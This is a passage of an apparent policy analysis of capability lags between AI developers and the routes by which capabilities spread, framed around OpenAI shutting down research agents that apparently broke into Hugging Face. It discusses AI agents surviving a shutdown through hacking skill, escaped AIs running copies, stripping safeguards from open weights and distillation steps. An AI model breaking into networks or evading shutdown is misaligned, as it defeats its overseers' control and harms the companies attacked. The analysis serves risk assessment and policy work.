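The figures for the number of agents are probably still about right. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data each time. By tracing a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that sent them, they estimated that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Hugging Face's own records also support the account of the break-in, and the company published its first description before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI.

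The account of the shutdown has much less independent support. Jackson and Ford point out that OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. The alert that led to the response came six days later. The investigators didn't examine how OpenAI found the agents, how it stopped them or whether it found every version of the model. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president said that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have done. The only evidence policymakers have on whether any weights left OpenAI is the company's own account and the work of outside advisers it hired, including the security firm CrowdStrike.

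## How many months separate the leading developers from the rest

When OpenAI shut down its research model in July 2026, the ability to break into companies' networks remained, because other developers' models could do some of the same things. How long a shutdown keeps an ability out of the world depends on how far behind the other developers are. Estimates of that gap made since 2025 range from a few weeks to about ten months, and much of the variation comes from what people compare and how they measure it.

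### Measuring the lag

Capability lag is the time between one developer or group reaching a level of ability and another reaching it. To measure it, people take the trailing model's score, find the date a leading model first scored as high, and count the days since then.

Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scores 337 on a long-running index from Artificial Analysis, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it was 93 days, because nobody had released a better open-weight model. The lag grows by a day every day and falls when a better open-weight model is released, so it is shorter on release day than on average.

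These lags measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Someone deciding whether to shut down the leading model needs to know how long the followers will take to reach the leader's present level, which nobody can measure until they reach it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Individual tests go out of date. Models from 2023 fail almost everything on a hard test from 2026, and the newest models get nearly full marks on tests from 2023. Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

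The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able the students are and how hard the questions are at the same time. As scaling01 explains, each test has a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise around that point. The predicted score is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

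Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 73%, and one at 170 should score 88%. Epoch AI's software finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best match all the real scores. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough to link them.

On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 scores 130 and GPT-5 from August 2025 scores 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so GPT-5 isn't 15% better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

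### Why eight points can mean four months

In October 2025, Epoch AI used the index to compare the best open-weight models with the best models overall since January 2023. The open-weight models lagged by an average of about three months, or 7 points. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the average lag since the start of that year was four months, or 8 points.

Those last two figures don't seem to fit together. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points should take

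8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9 months.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI decides that one model has caught up with another. Scores on the index are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results. An open-weight model counts as level with an earlier closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations, so it can count even when it is a few points behind. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

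For example, Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, 7.8 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, the best closed model at the end of May. A closed model first passed 151.6 on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so by strict matching K2.6 was 6.3 months behind on 28 May. If K2.6 also counts as level with GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 2.6 points higher, the lag is 3.7 months, because the leaders pulled clearly ahead only on 5 February 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a better model.

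The remaining difference, between 6 and 6.9 months, is within the margin of error. Epoch AI's 90% range for the average gap is 7 to 11 points, and gaining 7 points would take exactly six months at the long-run pace.

An open-weight model has *plausibly* caught up after four months and *probably* caught up after closer to six.

### The gap between the top closed developers

The companies at the front are usually only weeks apart. Gemini 3 Pro took the lead on Epoch AI's index in November 2025, and OpenAI took it back 23 days later with GPT-5.2. Google led again from 19 February 2026, but only for two weeks. Meta was a little further behind. In April 2026, its Muse Spark reached a level that the leaders had passed two months earlier.

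The leading developers were still close in October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

### The gap between closed and open-weight models

Most published estimates compare closed models with open-weight ones, which are the hardest to shut down.

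In Raschka's figures, the lag at release varies from model to model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December 2026.

Other researchers have measured the gap in hacking skill. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of hacking test from July 2026. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network test weaker evidence because it used fewer scenarios. Barry's *Open-weight AI models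 are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the newer GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's separate hacking index.

The lag is similar in quite different kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's measurements of task length, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model can finish half the time.

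| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average since 2023 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average for January to May | 4 months, or 6 by strict matching |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
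| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best Chinese open-weight model | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open-weight model | 6 months |

### The gap between the United States and China

China's lag can differ from the open-weight lag, though people often treat them as the same because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Willison notes that Moonshot was already selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October. China therefore reached Fable 5.1's level on Raschka's index after 52 days, while the public got the weights after 64. Chinese companies also keep some models closed, including several of Alibaba's.

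The difference would matter much more if Chinese companies stopped publishing weights. The best new open-weight models would then be American and about six months behind the leading developers instead of three, but China itself would be no further behind.

China's measured lag depends heavily on the index used. In July, scaling01 put the Chinese model Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American leaders on Artificial Analysis's main index, but more than four months behind on Epoch AI's. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 was particularly good at those.

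Either estimate of the gap is small, given that Bogaart and colleagues estimate that about 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. If AI models were shut down across the United States, China would therefore still have models a few months behind them.

### How many developers reach the same level

Epoch AI's scores from May 2026 can be used to count how many developers somebody would have to stop, which an average lag doesn't show. OpenAI's o3 was the first model to score at least 147, in April 2025.

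| Time after o3's release | Developers at 147 or above | Who had joined |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months (April 2025) | 1 | OpenAI |
| 6 months (October 2025) | 3 | xAI, Anthropic |
| 12 months (April 2026) | 8 | Google, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Z.ai, Meta |

These counts are minimums, because Epoch AI scores only models with enough public test results. They're also sensitive to the threshold. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell 0.3 points short of it in June 2025, and DeepSeek's V3.2 fell 0.5 short in December.

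The pattern is similar at a higher level, 150. GPT-5 was the first model to reach that level, in August 2025. Google and Anthropic passed that level within six months, and Meta, Moonshot AI and Alibaba had done so by late April 2026, eight and a half months after GPT-5 came out.

If OpenAI had withdrawn o3 on the day of its release, the public would have had nothing as good for nearly three months, until xAI released Grok 4. A year after o3's release, removing that level of ability from public use would have meant stopping at least eight developers, and anyone could already download Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

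### Tuning to public tests

Developers can train their models on tasks that resemble well-known tests, or accidentally leave the test questions in the training data. Either one raises a model's score more than its ability.

Private tests suggest that open-weight models are further behind than public tests indicate. In mid-2026, the best open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind closed models across nine public tests, but eight to ten months behind across eight private ones. Both figures measure the time from when a closed model first passes a given score on a test, usually a multiple of 5%, to when an open-weight model passes it too.

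The figures from private tests may be somewhat too high. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes set them up badly. OpenAI also had access to some of the material in FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, which could have helped its models reach high scores sooner. But Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and that its four-month figure may therefore be too low.

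Performance in everyday use is harder to measure. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scores higher than Claude Fable 5 across four tests of agents. The research firm's staff still prefer Fable for their own work, partly because the product built around it is better.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

All of these lags are measured between release dates, and a company can finish a model months before releasing it. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They also estimate that Fable 5 came out 114 days after Anthropic finished training Mythos, the larger model it is probably based on.

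The true lead is the public lag plus the leader's release delay, minus the follower's. If the public lag is three months, the leader waits 114 days to release and the follower waits one month, the true lead is nearly six months. scaling01 thinks that longer safety testing by American companies adds about a month to their real lead over China. Cloutier and colleagues object that such delays were longer in GPT-4's time, so they don't explain why public lags have become shorter.

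Shutting down a dangerous model is more useful before its release, because rivals are then further behind than public scores suggest and can't study the model or train on its answers. The research model that OpenAI stopped in July had not been released.

### Uneven skills

A developer can match the leaders at one task and be at least seven months behind at another. In July 2026, Kimi K3 led a public ranking for designing web pages and was about as good as Fable 5 at writing fast code for AI chips. But on FrontierMath it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older.

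K3 was also much weaker at hacking. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, examined it together, as described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can build a working attack from a known software flaw. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). CAISI had earlier found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still well behind the strongest closed American models.

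Hacking skill would help an AI survive a shutdown more than skill at web design. The lags of four to seven months in hacking are therefore a better guide than the three-month lag on general indexes to when other models could also survive a shutdown.

### Whether the gap is closing

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open-weight models are catching up faster with each era of language models. They identify three eras and measure how long open-weight models took in each to match the closed model that began it. In the era of reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, this took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. They conclude that the time halves with each era. But three eras are very few to base a trend on, and a fall from 8.5 months to six is much less than a halving.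 The leading developers have also released better models by the time open-weight models match the first model of an era.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) also shows the gap closing on the Artificial Analysis index, from 9.8 months in December 2024 to 3.4 in June 2026. On the private tests, however, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. The index applies the hard tests of 2026 to much older models, and yaroslavvb warns that the oldest ones score too low to be ranked reliably.

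Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose from three months to four, which it described as a slight widening. The change could easily be noise, because Epoch AI averaged the lags differently in the two studies and its 90% range for the earlier one was 1.1 to 5.3 months.

AISI has the most useful comparison over time because it runs the tests itself. It measured a lag in hacking of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, and of four to seven months in July 2026. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held since July.

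Forecasts that extend a trend line have done badly or disagree with each other. Dborin's *Prediction* extended the trend of the shrinking lag and forecast that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but Raschka put the lag on that day at 93 days. Mozilla found that the length of tasks open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open-weight models would close the present gap in about 11 months. scaling01's trend lines show China overtaking the United States in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch AI's index.

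The lag seems to have been roughly steady, at about three to seven months on most tests, rising and falling with new releases. There is decent evidence that it shrank in hacking between 2025 and mid-2026. The evidence that it shrank more generally comes mostly from public tests, which are the easiest for developers to train for.

The difference in ability can grow even when the lag in months stays the same. At 14 points a year, a four-month lag equals a difference of 4.7 points. At 25 points a year, scaling01's July estimate of Anthropic's pace, the difference is 8.3 points.

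### The time a lag gives people to prepare

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between an ability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. She argues that people can rarely stop the spread of an ability permanently, so they should use the delay to prepare.

AISI thinks similarly about hacking. Network defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have open-weight models that are as good. In AISI's December tests, the open-weight K3.1 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 came out in June and K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so defenders had about five months to do this.

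Defenders used the time, but they hadn't finished when it ran out. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a rush to repair software in October 2026, after people disclosed so many serious flaws that the month became known as "Black October". The specialists who respond to attacks were struggling to keep up. Lambert sees the rush as the system working, since more people and money were going into repairs.

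Published security fixes can also help attackers. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but hadn't yet reached users. The model figured out what each fix was for and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. For flaws like these, defenders have only the time between publishing a fix and installing it, however far behind open-weight models are in general.

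In four to seven months, a company can test its own network with a closed model, repair the servers it controls and replace exposed passwords. Cloud companies could tighten checks on customers who rent large machines, and developers could agree on who has the authority to order a shutdown. A few months is probably too short to pass a new law or replace equipment that nobody updates, such as the cheap television boxes in Anthropic's replication tests.

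Abilities take somewhat longer to reach home computers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. That would give defenders up to a year before an equally capable AI could run on machines that no cloud company controls.

The buffer is the time other developers will take to match the current leader, so people have to forecast it. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that a Chinese developer would match Mythos Preview 6.6 to 12.5 months after Anthropic announced it on 7 April. On Raschka's index, K3.1 Pro had passed Claude Fable 5 by 4 November, not quite seven months after that announcement. Fable 5 and Mythos Preview score within about a point of each other on Epoch AI's scale, so the catch-up seems to have come near the early end of the forecast. This is only a rough check because it mixes two indexes.

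All these lags come from a period when the leaders kept releasing models for others to learn from. Without new models from the leaders, the followers would probably progress more slowly, so shutting down the leaders might delay an ability by more than the usual lag.

### Why past lags could mislead

A company could also widen its lead by having its best unreleased model design the next one, as in Bostrom's scenario, while its rivals had only weaker models. A lead of a few months could then become very large, even if leads have never grown that way before.

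The usual measurement would be slow to show this. Suppose a follower is 8 points behind and both developers improve by 14 points a year. The leader then doubles its rate to 28 points a year while the follower stays at 14.

| Months after the leader speeds up | Gap in points | Backward-looking lag | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6.9 months | 6.9 months |
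| 6 | 15 | 6.9 months | 12.9 months |
| 12 | 22 | 9.4 months | 18.9 months |

After six months, the gap in ability has almost doubled, but the backward-looking lag hasn't changed because the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached before speeding up. Raschka's figure of 93 days therefore can't rule out that a leader has recently pulled ahead, particularly if it did so with an unreleased model.

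A few signs suggest that progress at the front is speeding up. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 was higher than the earlier trend predicted, and scaling01 found that Anthropic was improving faster than any other developer, even excluding Mythos Preview. Closed developers may also have an advantage because they can train directly on feedback from their many users, according to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026). But a few strong models don't show that the faster progress came from AI-driven research or that it will continue.

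Followers can use AI for research too. Kimi K3 was already about as good as Fable 5 at writing fast chip code, which reduces the computing time experiments need. If a follower's research speeds up as much as the leader's but a few months later, the leader could stay about the same number of months ahead. Research also needs chips to run experiments, and better ideas can only partly replace those chips. The need for chips would slow the leader, but it would slow followers with fewer chips even more.

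The answer greatly affects what a shutdown could achieve. In the example above, stopping the leader before it speeds up delays the ability by about seven months, compared with about 19 months for stopping it a year later, if the follower's speed doesn't change.

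## How capability passes from one developer to another

Developers can catch up with a leading model within months because they rarely have to repeat all the work behind it. They may be able to download a similar model, copy the leading model's methods, hire people who built it, train on its answers or steal it. If none of that works, they can wait until training gets cheaper. Shutting down the leading model would interrupt only one of these routes, training on its answers.

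| Route | What the other developer gets | What it still needs | If the original model is shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | The whole model | Chips to run it | Downloaded copies still work |
| Published methods and rediscovery | An idea, or just the knowledge that something works | Experiments and a training run | The idea is still known |
| Staff moves | Experience of what works | Experiments and a training run | Staff still have the experience |
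| Distillation | Some of the model's skills | A model of its own to train | No new answers, but saved ones still work |
| Theft | The whole model, or secret methods | Chips, and a training run if only methods were stolen | The stolen files still work |
| Falling cost | A cheaper way to reach the same ability | Money and skilled staff | Training still gets cheaper, though perhaps more slowly |

### Release of open weights

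A developer that publishes a model's weights passes on everything the model can do. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes this as irreversible. With a closed model, every request goes through machines the developer controls, so the developer can ban a user, add a safeguard or withdraw the model. After an open release, the developer can delete its Hugging Face page, but anyone who downloaded the files still has them and can upload them somewhere else.

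A developer can't repair the safeguards of a model it has already released, because nobody has to install the new version. People can also remove the safeguards that came with the model. A congressional report from November 2026 estimates that it cost $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of the newest model by Z.ai (also called Zhipu) from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

That report came from the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, who spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives its findings on three companies:

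- Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on machines belonging to American service providers. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer worked it out.
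- DoorDash's engineers have downloaded or tested models from at least six Chinese developers. The company has put 25 Chinese model families to substantial use, which it defines as at least $5,000 of computing each.

Airbnb and DoorDash had no contract with any Chinese developer and hadn't paid one. So if Alibaba wanted to recall Qwen, or the US government wanted to know who had it, there would be no customer list to start from. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models in the previous year. Downloads are a poor measure of how many companies have a model, because one company may download the same file many times, or download it once and copy it to hundreds of machines.

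A company can download a model, train it further, rename it and build it into a product that other companies then buy. The chairmen compare this with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress paid $5 billion to replace. Replacing it was slow and expensive, but people could at least find the equipment. The House Homeland Security Committee expects models derived from other models to be much harder to trace.

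Most companies could probably stop using a particular model fairly quickly. DoorDash said that replacing a model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. Deleting every copy would be much harder, because the old model can remain in a company's backups after the company switches to another.

In July 2026, the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). This ranking overstates their share of all AI use, since most people who use Claude, for example, don't go through OpenRouter. But it means many businesses now have a commercial reason to keep these models available.

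### Published methods and independent rediscovery

Just knowing that something is possible sometimes helps other developers achieve it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after the first one did. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers had their own within months.

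Some of them also did it with less computation. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1, compared with a very rough guess of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Rediscovery may not fully explain this result, because American intelligence agencies say that DeepSeek also trained on the answers of American models.

Leading developers have become more secretive to slow the spread of capability. OpenAI published GPT-2's design, data and training methods in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Cloutier and colleagues think secrecy only delays other developers, who work out what the leader did and build it into their own models.

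Even with a perfect description of a method, a follower wouldn't catch up at once. A new training run might take three months, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Followers also have to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, so they clearly haven't learned everything they need by copying. Leaders also read their rivals' papers, so published methods can spread an ability widely without helping followers overtake them.

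### Staff moving between firms

As companies published less, staff became more important as a source of ideas. By 2023, Pilz and colleagues thought improvements in training efficiency were spreading mainly through people changing employers. Someone who leaves a leading company knows which ideas worked and which expensive experiments failed, so the new employer doesn't have to repeat those experiments.

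There is little direct evidence of how much staff moves speed up followers. Epoch AI notes that researchers have moved from leading companies such as OpenAI to smaller ones such as France's Mistral AI, but others have moved the opposite way. The leaders also pay more, with junior researchers earning about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, so staff moves probably spread knowledge more among American companies than to China.

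Shutting down a whole company rather than one model would send its researchers looking for new jobs, and their knowledge would reach more developers than before.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer that has no access to the teacher's weights can do it in four steps:

1. It prepares a large set of questions on the skills it wants.
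2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers.
3. It gives its own model each question and the beginning of the teacher's answer, and has it predict the next token.
4. It adjusts the student's weights so that the token the teacher actually wrote becomes more likely.

Suppose the teacher's next word is "therefore" and the student gives that word a probability of 10%. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability, so the error is −ln(0.1) = 2.3. If training raises the probability to 50%, the error falls to 0.7. The developer repeats this over billions of tokens, and the student learns to reason and write more like the teacher.

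A developer that distils its own model can also copy the probabilities the teacher gave to all the words it didn't choose, which carry more information. A customer usually sees only the text, but can use the teacher for other work. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers to get scores for reinforcement learning.

#### How much distillation takes place

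Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about rivals doing it without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

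In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory naming the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say the six companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is central to how they develop models.

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through network addresses, payment patterns and details that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. These claims are fairly specific, but the post doesn't include the underlying records or any response from the three companies. Anthropic also competes with them and uses the findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

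Some of the dates in the agencies' advisory don't fit together. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. The data may have gone into later versions, or the dates may be wrong.

The advisory also says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Cloutier and colleagues date Fable 5's release to early June 2026, only about five weeks before Moonshot announced K3. Moonshot had probably done most of K3's training by then, so Fable's answers could have shaped only the last stages. These two problems don't clear the companies, but they make it harder to accept that distillation is the *core* of their work rather than a useful shortcut.

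#### What distillation can transfer

In the clearest public example, which is not disputed, DeepSeek distilled its own R1 into smaller open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Epoch AI compares their scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA, a multiple-choice science exam on which random guessing scores 25%.

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
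| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has 671 billion parameters in total. The largest student model was about a twentieth of that size and kept most of R1's performance. The smallest still solved most of the easier mathematics problems but scored close to chance on the science exam.

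Distillation doesn't take much data. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a developer match a stronger model on a broad range of tasks with several times less computing power, but not ten times less. The saving can be much larger for a single narrow skill. That is worrying if the skill is hacking, although the evidence for very large savings comes from mathematics.

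Student models tend to be worse at recalling facts, and they may do well on popular tests but badly on anything else. They also can't learn every kind of reasoning by imitation, so developers still need to run large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic expects students to lose the teacher's safeguards too, which seems likely when a developer collects only answers that demonstrate the skills it wants.

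A distilled student is a new model with some of the teacher's skills. Distillation therefore helps a capability survive the teacher's shutdown, but the teacher itself survives only in a much looser sense, if at all.

### Theft of weights or secrets

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets the whole model, including everything distillation would miss. Pilz and colleagues expect rival companies, governments and perhaps major terrorist groups to try this kind of theft. The file might take only minutes to copy over a fast connection, but a company can limit which machines hold it and watch for large transfers.

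Secret methods are easier to steal because a training recipe can fit in a short document, but the thief then has to pay for a training run, which takes months and may fail.

Theft is the hardest of these routes to measure, since both the thief and the victim have reasons to keep quiet. The usual comparisons of leaders and followers would also leave out a stolen model if the thief never offered it to the public. Nothing in OpenAI's account of its July incident suggests that the agents took any weights, so the incident is more a warning about access than an example of theft.

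Stolen weights are a more serious problem for a shutdown than stolen methods. If a government stole a model that the developer later found to be dangerous, the same system could still be running in another country after the developer deleted all its own copies. The government that stole it might not know about the danger.

### Falling cost

If other developers get no help from the leader at all, they can still catch up later because training gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues give two reasons. Between 2006 and 2021, the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better methods halved the computing needed for one image-recognition task every nine months. Together these cut the cost of training by a factor of

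2^(12/24) × 2^(12/9) = 1.41 × 2.52 ≈ 3.6 a year.

Actual training costs fell at a similar rate. Training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year. These examples are old, and the rate for today's models could be quite different.

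#### Two developers with different budgets

Lower costs have two effects. More developers can afford to reach a given level of ability (the *access effect*), and each developer can reach a higher level with the same money (the *performance effect*). *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) described both effects for training data, and Pilz and colleagues later applied them to spending on computing.

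Suppose one developer spends $1 billion on each training run and another spends $100 million. Training a model that can do some dangerous task costs $1 billion today, and that cost falls 3.6-fold a year for both developers.

| Time | Cost of a model that can do the task | What $100 million buys, at today's costs | What $1 billion buys, at today's costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $1 billion | $100 million | $1 billion |
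| After 1 year | $280 million | $360 million | $3.6 billion |
| After 2 years | $77 million | $1.3 billion | $13 billion |

The smaller developer can do the task after ln(10) ÷ ln(3.6) ≈ 1.8 years. By then, the larger developer is training models that would have cost $10 billion at the start. It is still ten times ahead in computing, but it is no longer the only developer with the dangerous ability. Someone with $100,000 would have to wait a little over seven years, unless a developer published the weights of a suitable model sooner.

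If the larger developer spends more, its models improve sooner, but the smaller one still reaches the original level after 22 months. Leading developers have raised their spending very quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's computing budget is growing fourfold a year. A large lead is therefore a poor guide to how soon others will match what the leader can do now.

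In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, yet Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. If training costs fell 3.6-fold a year and followers had no other help, a tenfold gap in spending should produce a lag of around 22 months. If distillation also cut the follower's costs fourfold, the remaining gap would be 2.5-fold and the lag about nine months. These figures are only illustrative, because training costs may now fall faster and the best Chinese developers may have larger budgets, but they suggest that followers are getting substantial help. Decentralised training, which pools computers, hasn't provided it so far because those runs are still much smaller.

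Pilz and colleagues point out that the developers who spend the most are likely to discover dangerous abilities first, and could use their stronger models to build defences. Such defences would work better in computer security than in biology, where a weaker model might design a toxic agent that a stronger one couldn't find a cure for.

A leader also loses its advantage if performance on a task reaches a limit. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model can improve on them very little. If an AI needs only a certain level of hacking skill to survive a shutdown, a cheap model that reaches that level later could be as hard to stop as the first model that did.

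#### The cost of running a model

The cost of running models has fallen faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a hard science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another could do it for 0.04 cents a question.

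The price of reaching a given score falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss, so part of the fall may come from investors' subsidies.

The cost of training a dangerous model determines how many developers can create one, while the cost of running it determines how many people or escaped AIs can keep a copy running. Hyperstack's 32 chips for one copy of K3 cost about $1,500 a day. If the cost of running a model with the same ability fell 13-fold in a year, it would be about $115 a day.

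A model can get cheaper per answer without fitting on a smaller machine. K3, for example, uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, but still needs memory for all of them. So the number of places that could run a copy may grow more slowly than the price per answer falls.

### What slows the spread

American export controls limit which AI chips companies can sell to China. Epoch AI thinks these controls, and China's difficulty in making enough chips of its own, will probably prevent Chinese developers from narrowing the gap much in the next two or three years. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said the gap may be widening.

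Chinese companies can get around the controls, though. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers brought $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia, and Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. The controls also don't stop anyone from downloading a finished model.

Anthropic argues that restricting chips also limits distillation, because doing it on a large scale takes advanced chips. This is probably true of the reinforcement learning that follows, but the imitation step is cheap. At six operations per parameter for each token, training a 32-billion-parameter student once on 4 billion tokens takes about

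6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ operations.

That is about the same as the Orion-100B test, which used 48 chips for two days. To slow distillation, developers have to make it harder to collect the teacher model's answers. Anthropic tries to detect suspicious accounts, but new accounts replace the ones it bans. The American agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers.

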